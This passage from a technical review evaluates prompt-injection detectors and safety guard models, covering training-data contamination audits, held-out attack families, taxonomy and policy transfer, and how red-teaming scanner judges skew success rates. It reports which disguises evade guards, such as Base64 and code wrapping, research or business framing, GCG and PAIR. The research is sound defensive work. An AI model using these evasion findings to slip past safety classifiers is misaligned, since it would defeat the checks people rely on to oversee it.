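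PIGuard is not the main cause of the poor agreement either, since removing it raises τ between BIPIA and AgentDojo only to 0.12. Prismor, a detector trained on two sets of direct prompt injections, caught 72.2% of AgentDojo's attacks but 15.2% of τ-bench's, while the detector Sheltron caught 20.1% of AgentDojo's and 95.2% of τ-bench's. Shared training data may explain some of these reversals, but the benchmarks also differ in their attacks and formats, and most developers have not released the data needed to determine the cause.

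### Horizon-Labs

Horizon-Labs, a detector released in 2026, had the best results on both agent benchmarks, and Liu found no overlap between its training data and either benchmark. At a 1% false-positive rate, it caught 82.2% of the attacks on AgentDojo and all of those on τ-bench. At its default threshold, it flagged none of AgentDojo's clean outputs and 0.7% of τ-bench's. Its developers have released a script that assembles its training data from public datasets. Liu searched the five of these datasets that contain attacks planted in documents or tool responses and found no attack text from BIPIA, AgentDojo or InjecAgent.

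A high score alone therefore doesn't show that a test was contaminated. Liu attributes the result to the form of the training data, because Horizon-Labs was trained on instructions planted in structured tool output. That fits both agent benchmarks but doesn't explain all the other scores. The larger version of Meta's Prompt Guard 2, whose model card mentions no training on agent data, caught 69.4% of attacks on AgentDojo and 57.9% on τ-bench with almost no false alarms. Prismor also did well on AgentDojo without training on agent data. Liu points out that AgentDojo's attacks are explicit orders to the model, much like direct injections, so familiar wording can help even when the format is new.

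Changing the format alone did not fix PIGuard's poor detection at a low false-positive rate either. AgentDojo labels each value in an output with a field name. When Liu removed the names, PIGuard's false-positive rate at the default threshold fell from 20.0% to 6.7%, with almost no change in detection. But at a 1% false-positive rate, PIGuard caught only 3.0% of the attacks.

### Another shared source in PIGuard's tests

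PIGuard's developers also wrote NotInject, the test they used to measure its false alarms. It consists of harmless sentences containing words common in attacks, such as "ignore". Li and Liu chose not to train on it because that would have made the evaluation unfair. Instead, they collected single words that an early version of PIGuard wrongly flagged and had OpenAI's GPT-4o mini write 1,000 harmless training sentences, each containing one to three of those words. The same model had written NotInject from the same instructions, also with one to three chosen words per sentence.

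Retraining with these sentences raised accuracy on NotInject from 64.3% to 87.3%. On difficult harmless prompts from PINT, a benchmark by the company Lakera, accuracy rose from 87.9% to 91.2%. Retraining therefore removed 64% of the errors on NotInject and 27% of those on PINT. Some of that difference is expected, because the PINT prompts do not focus on trigger words.

Mozilla.ai now publishes a registry of detector scores that uses a warning mark for contamination. Its documentation, *Benchmarks & Model Cards*, gives the example of a detector trained on the dataset it is scored on. On the registry's page for *PIGuard*, the NotInject score has the mark and the two BIPIA scores do not, even though PIGuard's training data included BIPIA's training half but not NotInject.

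### Repeating the audit

Unlike Fomin's leave-one-dataset-out test, most of this audit works on a finished detector:

1. Obtain the training data, or the script that assembles it. Liu could do this for only two of the fifteen detectors. Where it isn't available, a training cut-off date can help. Liu also used the general-purpose model Llama 3.1 8B as a detector, and its training data ends six months before AgentDojo's release, so it can't have memorised AgentDojo's attacks.
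2. Convert the training data and the benchmark to lower case, and replace every run of spaces or line breaks with a single space.
3. Search the training data for the first 80 characters of each attack string, the first 120 characters of each clean document and the opening sentence of each attack template. Count the benchmark's training and test halves separately.
4. Search for near-copies as well. Liu looked only for exact ones, so paraphrases and new attacks from the same templates escaped the search, and the overlap may be larger than reported. Jataayu's developer compared sequences of five tokens and removed any training example that shared at least 90% of its sequences with a test example, counted over all the sequences in either.
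5. Record the form of each match. The 1,116 BIPIA inputs were whole documents, while the InjecAgent attacks were short prompts, and PIGuard did much better on BIPIA.
6. Score the detector again without the matching attacks and documents. Then compare seen and unseen attacks within one format, with far more than nine unseen attacks.
7. Replay the tool calls of the agent that will use the detector, with and without planted attacks. Set the threshold on one group of harmless outputs and measure both error rates on another. Liu set it on the same outputs used for the final scores, which favours every detector. The model card for NeuralTrust's *prompt-guard-oss-small* warns that a threshold chosen for 1% false positives on validation data does not guarantee 1% elsewhere.

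Even a detector that passes every step has been tested only against fixed attacks. Liu therefore treats the detection rates, including those of Horizon-Labs, as upper limits on how well the detectors would do against an attacker who adapts to them.

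## Guard models facing attack families they were not trained on

Even when a guard model's training data is private, an outsider can write new prompts and compare the guard's accuracy on them with its accuracy on public prompts. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) did this for ten released guards, including models from Alibaba, IBM, Meta and NVIDIA.

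### Public prompts and new ones

The public set had 1,300 prompts: 800 harmful requests and jailbreaks from three published collections, and 500 harmless messages to a chat assistant. Young wrote another 145 prompts for the study. Of these, 47 presented a request as research and 28 as business. Another 30 used social engineering, multi-step scenarios or policy edge cases, ten of each. The remaining 40 were direct orders to ignore the rules, messages about mental-health crises, plainly dangerous requests and ten harmless prompts. Young warns that the choice of prompts may favour attack styles that the author expected to succeed.

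The table shows five of the guards. The intervals are based on the number of prompts in each set. The last two columns cover only harmful prompts, and their values are ranges because Young doesn't report how many of the ten harmless new prompts each guard let through.

| Guard | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Gap in points (95% interval) | Harmful prompts caught, public | Harmful prompts caught, new |
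|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 57.2 (49 to 65) | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 45.6 (37 to 54) | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 64.8% | 24.1% | 40.6 (33 to 48) | 48–49% | 19–26% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 26.2 (19 to 34) | 21–22% | 19–27% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 6.5 (−2 to 15) | 49–51% | 46–53% |

Qwen3Guard was the most accurate guard overall but lost the most accuracy on the new prompts. Granite Guardian 3.2 5B lost the least, and its result is compatible with no loss. A community version of LlamaGuard was the least accurate overall, with 38.0% of all prompts right, but Young does not report its score on the new prompts separately. Of the other nine guards, Nemotron did worst on the new prompts.

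Some of these gaps come from the mix of harmless and harmful prompts in each set. A guard that never flagged anything would get 38% of the public set right and 7% of the new set, a gap of about 32 points. LlamaGuard-3-8B behaves similarly: it passed 97% of harmless prompts and caught 22% of harmful ones. Its 26-point gap disappears when only harmful prompts are counted, but Qwen3Guard's remains between 53 and 62 points.

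Young proposes judging guards mainly by how well they generalise, and ranks them by the gap between their accuracy on the new prompts and on the others. But a small gap doesn't show that a guard is accurate, since random guessing would produce no gap. Granite Guardian 3.2 5B caught about half of the harmful prompts in each set and misclassified 34% of the harmless ones. It and LlamaGuard-3-1B had the highest accuracy on the new prompts, but also misclassified the most harmless prompts overall. Because 93% of the new prompts are labelled harmful, flagging too much raises a guard's accuracy on them.

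### Contamination or harder prompts

Young suggests that the guards overfitted to public benchmarks or were trained on them, but concedes that the study can't prove it. Nobody searched the guards' training data for the public prompts.

The results by category suggest that the difficulty of a prompt mattered more than whether it was new to the guard. Guards misclassified 57% of one public collection of jailbreaks, even though it dates from 2022 and 2023 and developers had plenty of time to train on it. They misclassified 55% of another public collection, but only 9% to 28% of JailbreakBench's requests, depending on the category.

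Results on the new prompts varied just as much. Guards got 97% of the business-framed prompts wrong and 77% of the research-framed ones. On the 40 new prompts without such framing, they seem to have been right roughly 70% to 90% of the time. That estimate is loose because the results by category cover nine guards that Young doesn't name. Still, a guard that had only memorised old prompts should do badly on all new ones, with or without such framing.

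Some labels are also doubtful. One edge case asks which household chemicals people should never mix, and a social-engineering prompt asks for a late refund after a grandmother's death. A guard could correctly let both prompts through, especially if its developer's policy differs from Young's, even though Young's annotators agreed closely on the labels, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.89 (1 is perfect agreement).

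Harder prompts don't fully explain the drop in scores. Qwen3Guard beat Granite Guardian 3.3 8B by 6 points on the public set but trailed it by 13 on the new one. The two guards do about equally well on harmless prompts, so excessive flagging can't explain the reversal. If the new prompts were simply harder for everyone, both guards should have lost about the same amount, but Qwen3Guard lost 19 points more. Familiarity with the public prompts might explain those 19 points, as might a difference in policy. I would not attribute the other 38 points it lost to contamination without searching the training data.

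### Choosing what to hold out

Young's new prompts differ from the public ones in author, technique, wording, date and perhaps harmfulness, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered. A family hold-out changes fewer things at once. It works like Fomin's leave-one-dataset-out test, except that the developer removes one attack family instead of one dataset, both from the training data and from any data used to choose settings.

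How well a guard model scores on unfamiliar attack families depends heavily on how the developer defines the families. The developer can divide attacks by technique, for example by separating role-play from encoded text. For an AI agent, the developer can instead hold out from training the attacks that arrive through one connector, an outside service such as an email account or a calendar. Holding out the attacks written by one model removes that model's habits of phrasing from the training data, although another model may share many of them.

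A hold-out by date tests the guard only on attacks that appeared after its training data ended. It is the only one of these methods that an outsider can apply to a finished guard whose training data is private. However, many new prompts reuse old techniques, so a recent date doesn't guarantee that the attack family is new to the guard. Later attacks may also be harder to detect than earlier ones.

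### The same requests in disguise

In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) took 100 unsafe plain-language requests from Aegis, a public AI safety dataset, and rewrote each one in three ways without changing its content. LlamaGuard-8B flagged 72 of the plain requests, 50 when they were inside a template, 20 inside program code and 12 in Base64, a standard encoding. The 95% interval for the Base64 figure is 7% to 20%.

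Because the requests are the same, neither their subjects nor doubtful labels can explain the drop in detection. If half of real attacks were plain requests and the rest were split evenly among the three disguises, the guard would catch 50% of attacks. A test using only plain requests would overstate that rate by 22 points.

The disguises may still be harder to read. A guard that can't decode Base64 will miss a request encoded in it, however varied its training was. Yang and colleagues also assume that LlamaGuard was not trained on these techniques, but they had no way to check this.

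AdaptiveGuard is a guard model that learns from attacks after release. It detects inputs unlike its training data and updates itself on each one. For each of ten attack families, its developers updated it on about 50 examples and tested it on 50 others. It reached its best detection rate after a median of two updates, and it caught every test attack in most families.

A guard can probably learn from two examples that a certain template means an attack, which is much easier than learning to recognise harm inside the template. To find out which of these the guard had learned, the team would need to test it on harmless requests in the same disguises. They tested for false alarms only on plain-language prompts, so a guard that blocked everything in Base64 would have passed.

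AdaptiveGuard flagged 95.5% of the attacks from the ten families as unlike its training data, but this is not a clean hold-out result either. The team had trained it to spot unfamiliar attacks using 17,176 prompts from another jailbreak collection, and they report no check for the ten families in that collection.

### Connectors, attack types and attackers held out separately

*AgentRedBench* (Dingeto and Leeney, 2026) tests injections that reach an AI agent through 24 connectors, including Gmail, Slack and Salesforce. An attacker model writes a new injection for each run, but every injection follows one of five types in the benchmark's taxonomy. The three types that work often enough to matter are planting a link in the agent's reply, changing the recipient of a message and changing its content.

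AgentRedGuard is a small classifier trained on 660 attacks and 3,070 harmless tool outputs from the benchmark. Two Claude models wrote all the training attacks.

| Held out of training | Attacks tested | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Four connectors | 133 | 99.2% |
| Links in replies | 146 | 87.0% |
| Changed content | 176 | 88.6% |
| Changed recipients | 338 | 81.7% |
| Attacks written by GPT-5.4 mini | 269 | 85.5% |
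| Attacks written by Gemini 3 Flash | 90 | 90.0% |
| Attacks that start in one connector and act through another | 220 | 88.2% |

The main version flagged none of 110 realistic harmless outputs. Its performance barely fell with new connectors, but it fell 9 to 14 points from the first row with a new attacker model and 11 to 18 points with a new attack type. These differences are approximate because each row uses different attacks, but a developer who held out only connectors would have missed most of the drop.

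Even the lower scores were measured on attacks that share one source. Every attacker model received the same definitions of the attack types. The scenarios also specify the link, address or code that a successful attack must get the agent to use, so two attackers given the same scenario have good reason to include the same string. GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3 Flash wrote their attacks for 96 scenarios from the set that had supplied the training data.

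Dingeto and Leeney explain that the attacks share surface signs, such as audit-log labels and certain web domains, which a small classifier can learn without much understanding. They give this as a reason to use a small classifier, but it is also grounds to expect lower scores on injections from elsewhere, and they report no test on another benchmark's attacks. Four other open guards caught between 0% and 9.8% of the 133 attacks, but only AgentRedGuard was trained on this source, so the comparison favours it, much as Snort's own signatures favoured Snort.

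One of their failed experiments shows how held-out data can fail to reveal a shortcut. They trained a variant that read the user's request together with the tool's output, hoping it would detect mismatches between them. On the held-out data, it detected every attack with no false alarms. But when they paired harmless outputs with requests from attack scenarios, it flagged 80% of them, and when they paired attacks with requests from harmless runs, its detection rate fell to 60%. The variant had largely learned which set of requests went with attacks, and the held-out data didn't expose this because both sets also appeared in training.

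A hold-out therefore supports claims only about the kind of change it introduces. The 99.2% is good evidence that AgentRedGuard can handle a new connector when the attacks are of known types and come from a familiar writer. It is no evidence about a new taxonomy, so a developer who wants to claim that the guard can handle one has to hold out the taxonomy too.

### Training on plain requests alone

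In one recent experiment, holding out attack families barely reduced performance. Obidov, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *AttentionSwitch*, describe a defence that changes how readily a language model refuses, rather than adding a separate guard. It strengthens or weakens a fifth of the model's attention heads, the components that combine information from different parts of the text. They trained it on 15 harmful and 15 harmless prompts and tested it on five models with nine attack families, using 235 prompts from each.

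The models rejected an average of 96.58% of attacks when trained on harmful examples from three families (plain requests, human-written jailbreaks and GCG, which adds a computer-optimised string to a request), and 96.44% when trained on harmful examples from plain requests only. Repeating the three-family training with other random seeds changed the average by about as much as the difference between these two results.

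The undefended models already rejected 71.2% of the same attacks, so the defence added fewer rejections than the headline figure suggests. But plain requests alone were enough to stop 88% of the attacks that had succeeded. Rejection of human-written jailbreaks rose from 57% to 94%, and rejection of PAIR, in which an attacker model keeps rewriting the prompt, rose from 49% to 94%.

There are good reasons to think this transfer is real. The harmful training prompts contained no jailbreak format, so the defence couldn't learn one as a shortcut. The models still answered 98.5% of ordinary prompts, and they refused 10.3% of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, compared with 8.6% before. Most importantly, the defence works inside the model that has to interpret the request to answer it. If that model can already detect the harm behind a disguise, a few examples may be enough to train it to refuse,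 whereas a small separate guard may never detect the harm at all.

The nine attack families in the AttentionSwitch test are less varied than their names suggest. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of jailbreak defences, sorts jailbreaks into five groups: manual, optimisation-based, generated by another model, implicit (which includes encoding and translation) and multi-turn. Six of the nine families are optimisation-based. They add strings to a request but leave the request readable, so the resulting prompt is close to the training data of a defence trained on plain requests. For the version trained on three families, five of the six unseen families were related to GCG.

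This overlap inflates the average only slightly. If the optimisation-based, human-written and model-generated attacks each had equal weight, the version trained on plain requests would still reject about 95%. But the hold-out was incomplete in other ways. The team chose the training settings using examples of human-written jailbreaks and GCG, and the harmful prompts for training and testing came from the same four public benchmarks. The attacks were also fixed in advance. When attackers could adapt GCG and PAIR to the defended models, the average rejection rate for those two families fell from 95% to 85%.

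The test included no encoded, translated or multi-turn attacks, and LlamaGuard's largest losses were on requests hidden in code or Base64, so the two studies don't contradict each other. AttentionSwitch shows that training on plain requests can carry over to attacks that leave the request readable or rephrase it. Nobody has tested whether it also carries over to Base64.

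## Guard models scored under a different taxonomy

Most detectors that share a benchmark's categories have also trained on its prompts, so it is hard to measure how much sharing categories alone inflates a score. One experiment comes close by giving the same model the same attacks twice, with and without the taxonomy that describes them.

### GPT-5 with and without the taxonomy

*Guarding the Guardrails*, by Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, describes a red-teaming challenge in which 48 master's students attacked Minerva, a small Italian and English language model. The students produced 1,364 dialogues, and 185 of their attacks worked. The researchers labelled the dialogues with a taxonomy of about thirty techniques in seven families, such as impersonation, persuasion and obfuscation. They compiled it from earlier lists and refined it after seeing the students' attacks.

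OpenAI's GPT-5 then served as a detector on 91 of the successful attacks. In one task, it read the user's messages and decided whether the user was attempting a jailbreak. In the other, it read the dialogue up to the model's last answer and named the techniques in use.

| Task | Without the taxonomy | With the taxonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising a jailbreak attempt | 60 of 91 (65.9%) | 71 of 91 (78.0%) |
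| Naming the family (average recall) | 22% | 26% |
| Naming the technique | 14% | 20% |
| Naming the variant of the technique | 17% | 23% |

In both tasks, the run with the taxonomy is a same-source test, because the researchers had fitted the taxonomy to these dialogues. The naming task is more circular, since its answer key also consists of the taxonomy's labels. But its gains were smaller, at 4 to 6 points, and GPT-5 still missed about three quarters of the labels when given the full list.

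The 12-point gain in recognising attempts is probably not due to chance. With the taxonomy, GPT-5 caught 13 attacks it had previously missed but missed 2 it had caught, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 4 to 20 points for the gain. But the gain doesn't measure inflation (*d_in* − *d_out*), because the team did not test GPT-5 on attacks from outside the taxonomy. If the taxonomy helped only with listed attacks, and unlisted ones were otherwise equally hard, inflation would be at its maximum of about 12 points. If the taxonomy also helped GPT-5 spot unlisted attacks, inflation would be smaller.

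The test included no harmless dialogues, so the taxonomy's long list of techniques may simply have made GPT-5 more likely to flag any dialogue. The taxonomy may also have changed what GPT-5 counted as a jailbreak. The largest gain, 29 points, was on attempts to make Minerva state falsehoods. Many people would not call these jailbreaks, but the taxonomy lists planting false facts as a technique.

### Shared categories without shared wording

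Unlike GPT-5, a set of text patterns can't infer what "persuasion" might look like in a new dialogue, and two rule-based detectors did badly on attacks whose categories they were meant to cover.

*PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) sorts prompt injections into six types. Shire and Kim wrote a simple detector from the same taxonomy, with patterns for override phrases, requests for the system prompt, role-play and encoded text. These patterns correspond to four of the six types, which make up about 66% of the benchmark's 2,070 test attacks. The detector caught 3.5% of all the attacks, so it caught at most about 5% of those in the four types.

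The benchmark's other detectors show how little the shared categories were worth.

| Detector | Link to the benchmark | Attacks caught | Harmless security-related prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written patterns | Written from its taxonomy | 3.5% | 22.9% |
| Llama Guard 3-1B | None, trained on a general safety taxonomy | 42.0% | 18.0% |
| ProtectAI's injection classifier | None, trained on other data | 85.8% | 21.6% |
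| DeBERTa, a small language model | Trained on its training split | 96–100%, depending on the type | 38.3% |

Llama Guard caught twelve times as many attacks as the patterns did, although its training taxonomy covers harmful content in general rather than injections specifically. The patterns raised no false alarms on ordinary text but flagged 337 of 1,472 harmless prompts about security, so they matched security vocabulary far more often than they matched attacks.

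According to Shire and Kim, a separate set of rules sorted every attack into one of the six types, so the categories were not the obstacle. Those rules must have been much broader than the detector's, and presumably only had to separate one type of attack from another.

Corll (2026), in *The Mirror Design Pattern*, similarly reports that 75 hand-written patterns in ten attack categories caught 14.1% of attacks. The comparison is less exact because the test attacks follow a different list of eight categories and come in four languages. If the test has the same mix as the training data, about a quarter of its attacks are in Russian, Chinese or Arabic. Even if the patterns did not work outside English, they would then have caught only about 19% of the English attacks.

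The reported precision of 99.2% can't come from the 248 attacks in Corll's main test. A 14.1% catch rate would mean 35 attacks caught, and a single false alarm would then lower precision to 97%. Corll probably took the figures for the patterns from a larger set. A simple classifier that counts short character sequences caught 96% of the 248 attacks, but its training data was organised by the same eight categories and four languages.

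A shared category list therefore does little to raise a rule-based detector's score unless the rules and tests also share wording, as Maiorano's and Munirathinam's did in places. The invented filter's 95% is suspicious because two engineers who shared only the names of ten attack types would be unlikely to agree so well. They probably shared sample phrases too.

### Training under one taxonomy and testing under another

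Language models can apply a category to wording they have never seen, so the effect of shared categories needs to be tested separately for them. The simplest way is to train a guard under policy A and test it under policy B, but B's prompts may be easier or harder than A's. Testing two guards on each other's benchmarks, as Mutz and colleagues proposed for intrusion detection, cancels much of that difference.

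*UNIGUARD* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) reports the F1 scores, out of 100, needed for such a table. PolicyGuard and DynaGuard are guards that read a list of rules along with the material to be judged. The developers of each guard also made a benchmark. PolicyGuardBench contains logs of AI agents using websites, and DynaBench contains conversations.

| Guard | PolicyGuardBench | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|
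| PolicyGuard-4B | 87.6 | 72.0 |
| DynaGuard-4B | 59.3 | 75.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 81.8 | 76.9 |

PolicyGuard beats DynaGuard by 28 points on its own benchmark and loses by 3.5 on DynaGuard's. Suppose each score is the sum of the guard's general quality, the benchmark's easiness and a bonus for playing at home. Adding the two home scores, subtracting the two away scores and halving the result removes everything except the bonus:

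home bonus = ½ [(87.6 + 75.5) − (72.0 + 59.3)] ≈ 16 points

This estimate depends heavily on one score, DynaGuard-4B's 59.3 on PolicyGuardBench. In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) tested the same model on the same benchmark and got 77.0, which would cut the bonus to about 7 points. The two papers report almost the same score for Llama Guard on this benchmark, so the difference probably comes from how each team ran DynaGuard. The bonus also reflects familiarity with web logs or conversations, not just with the policies.

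Format may matter more than policy here. Pham and colleagues trained UniGuard, a small guard model, on 1,000 ordinary safety cases, many of them rewritten as conversations and agent logs. Its F1 on PolicyGuardBench was 64.8, compared with 4.3 for the guard they started from. On DynaBench it reached 74.9, nearly matching DynaGuard-4B, without training on DynaBench's rules. Adding training data with explicit policies mainly improved the PolicyGuardBench score. Pham and colleagues take this to mean that learning formats and learning policies complement each other.

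The increase from 4.3 to 64.8 may overstate the improvement, because a guard that flags too much can still get a high F1 score when violations are common. If half the cases were violations, a guard that flagged everything would score 67.

### Leaving out a whole taxonomy

A leave-one-taxonomy-out test works like Fomin's leave-one-dataset-out test, but it also removes the held-out dataset's category list. Bei, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran one in *PolicyMem* on a guard that judges a model's answers. They used five public datasets with 11 to 20 categories each, 77 in all.

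PolicyMem turns the text of each category into a small set of directions in a 256-dimensional space. It turns each question and answer into a vector of length one in the same space. The score for category *p* is the share of the vector's squared length that lies along the category's directions:

*e_p* = ‖*U_p*ᵀ *z*‖²

Here *z* is the vector for the question and answer, and the columns of *U_p* are the category's mutually orthogonal directions. In a hypothetical two-dimensional case, an answer with *z* = (0.8, 0.6) scores 0.64 on a category whose only direction is the first axis. The overall score is the highest *e_p* across categories, so an answer looks unsafe if it closely fits any one of them.

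With all five taxonomies in training, the average AUC was 0.958. When the team trained on four taxonomies and tested on the fifth, without its categories, the average was 0.930. The chance that a random safe answer scores higher than a random unsafe one rose from 4.2% to 7.0%. This drop in AUC is a third of the drop for Fomin's probe, even though this test changed the categories as well as the prompts and labelling habits.

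The good result may be due to how much the five taxonomies have in common. They all cover harmful content, so an answer that violates an unfamiliar category for violent crime can score high on a familiar one for violence. Largely the same researchers made two of the datasets, BeaverTails and SafeRLHF, so holding out one left a closely related dataset in training, as happened with AdvBench and HarmBench in Fomin's work. The result is evidence about performance on a new list of familiar harms, but much weaker evidence about performance on, for example, a company's hiring rules.

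In use, the guard also needs a threshold, and Bei and colleagues caution that a single one may not suit every taxonomy.

### Supplying the new policy as text

Some guards can take the new policy as input. Bei and colleagues added the category text from Aegis 2.0, one of the five datasets, to a PolicyMem guard that had received no labelled examples from that dataset. Detection reached 92% of the level achieved with full training, but the guard was much worse at identifying which category an answer violated, with a mean average precision of 0.27 (1 would be a perfect ranking). Fifty examples per category raised this score to 93% of the fully trained level.

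Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *GSPR*, trained guards on 19 taxonomies and put the relevant categories into each prompt. They tested the guards on four datasets with taxonomies seen in training and four with unseen taxonomies. Accuracy was about 93% on the unseen taxonomies and 86% on the seen ones, but only because the datasets with unseen taxonomies are easier. The untrained base models also did better on them. Subtracting the base model's score from the guard's gives a fairer comparison.

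| Base model | Gain in safe/unsafe accuracy, seen | Same, unseen | Gain in naming the category, seen | Same, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.3 points | 6.0 | 36.4 | 25.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 2.5 points | 0.4 | 5.8 | 3.4 |

Training improved safe/unsafe verdicts by 1.4 to 2.1 points more on familiar taxonomies than on new ones, and it improved category naming by 2.4 to 11.1 points more. A shared taxonomy therefore seems to raise scores less on a test of safe/unsafe verdicts alone than on one that also includes category naming.

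The results behind these averages differ widely between datasets. On HEx-PHI, where every prompt is harmful, the Qwen2.5 guard's accuracy rose from 77.6% to 97.2%, which accounts for most of its gain on the unseen taxonomies. On OpenAI's moderation dataset, its accuracy fell from 87.7% to 83.4% while its F1 rose slightly, so the guard must have caught more violations but added even more false alarms, at least by OpenAI's labels.

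The LPG guard also receives its rules as text, and its results again show that raw scores on different benchmarks are a poor guide to transfer. Its F1 was 96.9 and 58.8 on two benchmarks that resemble its training data, and between 77.9 and 96.4 on three unseen ones. Compared with the general-purpose model Qwen3-4B, LPG gained 25 and 32 points on the familiar benchmarks and 5, 13 and 24 points on the unseen ones, with the 24-point gain on PolicyGuardBench. LPG therefore sometimes improved nearly as much on new rules as on familiar benchmarks.

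### When two policies disagree

A guard can also score lower under a new policy because it is correctly applying the old one. Suppose a developer trains a guard for a general chatbot and lets users ask about medicine doses. On the developer's test, the guard catches 90% of unsafe prompts. A school whose policy forbids questions about doses then tests the guard on 500 prompts it considers unsafe. The developer's policy also forbids 400 of these but allows the other 100, which are about doses. Two quite different guards, P and Q, could get the same score on the school's test.

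| Prompts | Flagged by guard P | Flagged by guard Q |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden by both policies (400) | 360 (90%) | 320 (80%) |
| Forbidden only by the school (100) | 2 (2%) | 42 (42%) |
| All prompts (500) | 362 (72.4%) | 362 (72.4%) |

Both guards score 17.6 points lower than they did on the developer's test. Guard P still performs as well under the policy it was built for. Guard Q has become worse at catching prompts that both policies forbid, but its score doesn't show this because it also flags questions that its own policy allows.

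A short formula separates the causes. Let *a* be the share of the new policy's unsafe prompts that the old policy also forbids. Let *d_old* be the detection rate on the old test, *d_both* the rate on prompts that both policies forbid, and *d_new* the rate on prompts that only the new one forbids. Then

fall in score = (*d_old* − *d_both*) + (1 − *a*)(*d_both* − *d_new*)

The part before the plus sign is the loss on prompts whose status has not changed, and the part after it is the loss from the disagreement between the policies. For guard P, the first part is 0 and the second is 0.2 × 0.88, or 17.6 points. For guard Q, the first part is 10 points and the second is 0.2 × 0.38, or 7.6 points.

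The school may not care about the difference, since either guard would let through 138 prompts that the school forbids. But someone using the fall to estimate how much the developer's test overstated the guard's performance would get 17.6 points for guard P, when the right answer under the developer's policy is zero. Disagreement between the policies can also affect false alarms. If the developer forbids betting tips and the school does not, a correct flag under the developer's policy counts as a false alarm under the school's.

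Corll found that the character-sequence classifier and Meta's Prompt Guard 2 both caught only about 21% of a set of rephrased prompts from JailbreakBench. The prompts were plain requests for harmful content, such as help with making bombs, and didn't try to override instructions. Both detectors are meant to catch override attempts, so most of their misses were correct under Corll's definition, although they had at first looked like a weakness against paraphrase. Maiorano's rules had scored zero on AdvBench for much the same reason.

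The confusion also affects training data. Of 167 examples that Corll removed while cleaning the collection, 34% were harmful-content requests labelled as prompt injections. A detector trained on those labels would have learned a mixture of two policies.

### Separating disagreement from failure

To apply the formula, a tester has to know which prompts both policies forbid. The tester usually starts by mapping which old category, if any, covers each new one. BeaverTails has 14 categories and Aegis 2.0 has 20, so a complete comparison involves 280 pairs. Categories with similar titles can also cover different content, and a mistake in the map can misclassify hundreds of prompts.

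People also agree less about a prompt's category than about whether it is harmful. Shire and Kim had two annotators check samples of their data. The two annotators agreed on whether a prompt was benign for 199 of 200 prompts from the harmless set, but agreed on the attack type for only 81% of 150 injections. A tester who maps categories therefore has to read examples from each category as well as its definition.

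Using the map, the tester can score the guard only on prompts that both policies treat alike. This takes little extra work, and in the invented case it distinguishes guard P, at 90%, from guard Q, at 80%. However, it discards a fifth of the school's unsafe prompts, and would discard a larger share if the policies differed more. The remaining prompts are also likely to be the clearest cases, because policies tend to diverge on borderline ones. The score may then be too high, as in medical studies without borderline patients.

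Relabelling keeps the disputed prompts. Annotators read each one and decide what the old policy would have required, and the tester scores the guard against those answers. This takes the most labour, particularly for long policies. DynaBench examples average 13.8 rules and have as many as 91.

The annotators should not know what the guard decided, and the tester should choose the prompts before looking at the guard's mistakes. If people review only the apparent errors, every corrected label raises the score, while faulty labels that happen to match the guard's decisions stay uncorrected. Corll inspected the JailbreakBench prompts only after the low score. The conclusion is convincing because the prompts are clearly outside the detector's task, but a set with an unexpectedly high score might not have been inspected.

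None of these methods removes differences in difficulty. The 400 prompts that both policies forbid may be harder than those in the developer's test, which could explain part of guard Q's 10-point loss. Running an untrained base model on both sets, as the GSPR comparison allows, gives some idea of how much of the loss is due to difficulty.

A guard model that receives its policy as text should apply that policy, so its wrong verdicts can't be excused as following the rules it was trained on. Li, Zhao and Xiao tested whether guards apply the policy they are given by taking unsafe examples, deleting only the rules that each one broke, and checking whether the verdict changed to safe. It did in 82% of cases for a version of Qwen3-4B that reasons before answering and in 64% for the ordinary version, but in only 36% for DynaGuard-8B, which was trained specifically to apply user-written rules.

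The comparison probably makes the ordinary Qwen model look better than it is. That model flagged few violations even with the full list of rules, and a model that calls nearly everything safe is less likely to flag content wrongly once the relevant rule is removed. Some examples may also have broken a remaining rule that the labels missed. Even so, DynaGuard seems to have judged much of the content by what it had learned in training, so a score under a new written policy may still partly reflect the policy learned in training.

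Reordering the rules, without changing the content or policy, lowered DynaGuard-8B's average accuracy on another benchmark from 81.7% to 74.2%. That drop is larger than the differences of about 2 points in GSPR's verdicts between seen and unseen taxonomies. A tester who wants to attribute a gap that small to the taxonomy would first have to average over several orderings of the rules.

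## Red-teaming scanners that write the attacks and judge the answers

When a team tests a guard model, it is measuring the guard's mistakes. A red-teaming scanner instead attacks a target model and uses a judge to decide which answers count as successful attacks. The judge's mistakes are therefore also counted in the attack success rate, where they look like weaknesses or strengths of the target.

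### Attacks that come with their own judge

Scanners need automatic judges because one scan can produce tens of thousands of answers, as garak's *Understanding detectors* explains. Garak, the open-source scanner whose prompts Munirathinam borrowed, sorts its attacks into groups called probes. Its judges, called detectors, read the target's answers, not the attacks. Each probe lists the detectors that should score the answers to it, and garak loads only those by default. Users can choose others, but NVIDIA's *Selecting Probes* describes the default as appropriate for most audits.

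One pair deals with the "Do Anything Now" jailbreak, which tells the model to mark its answers "[DAN]". The matching detector searches for that marker, so it would count "[DAN] I can't help with that" as a successful attack and miss a harmful answer without the marker. Garak's *Detector Quality Metrics* acknowledges that successful attacks without the expected text point to cases the detector doesn't cover.

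Other tools give the attacker and the judge the same policy text. In AgentRedBench, Dingeto and Leeney gave the attacker model and the judge identical definitions of the five attack types. *AMT-X* (2026) links the two roles even more closely. A jury of models scores each turn of a conversation, the attacker uses those scores to choose its next technique, and the same jury then decides whether the attack worked.

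### How a judge's errors change the success rate

Let *p* be the true success rate, *t* the share of real successes that the judge catches, and *f* its false-alarm rate, meaning the share of failed attacks that it counts as successes. Then

measured success = *p* · *t* + (1 − *p*) · *f*

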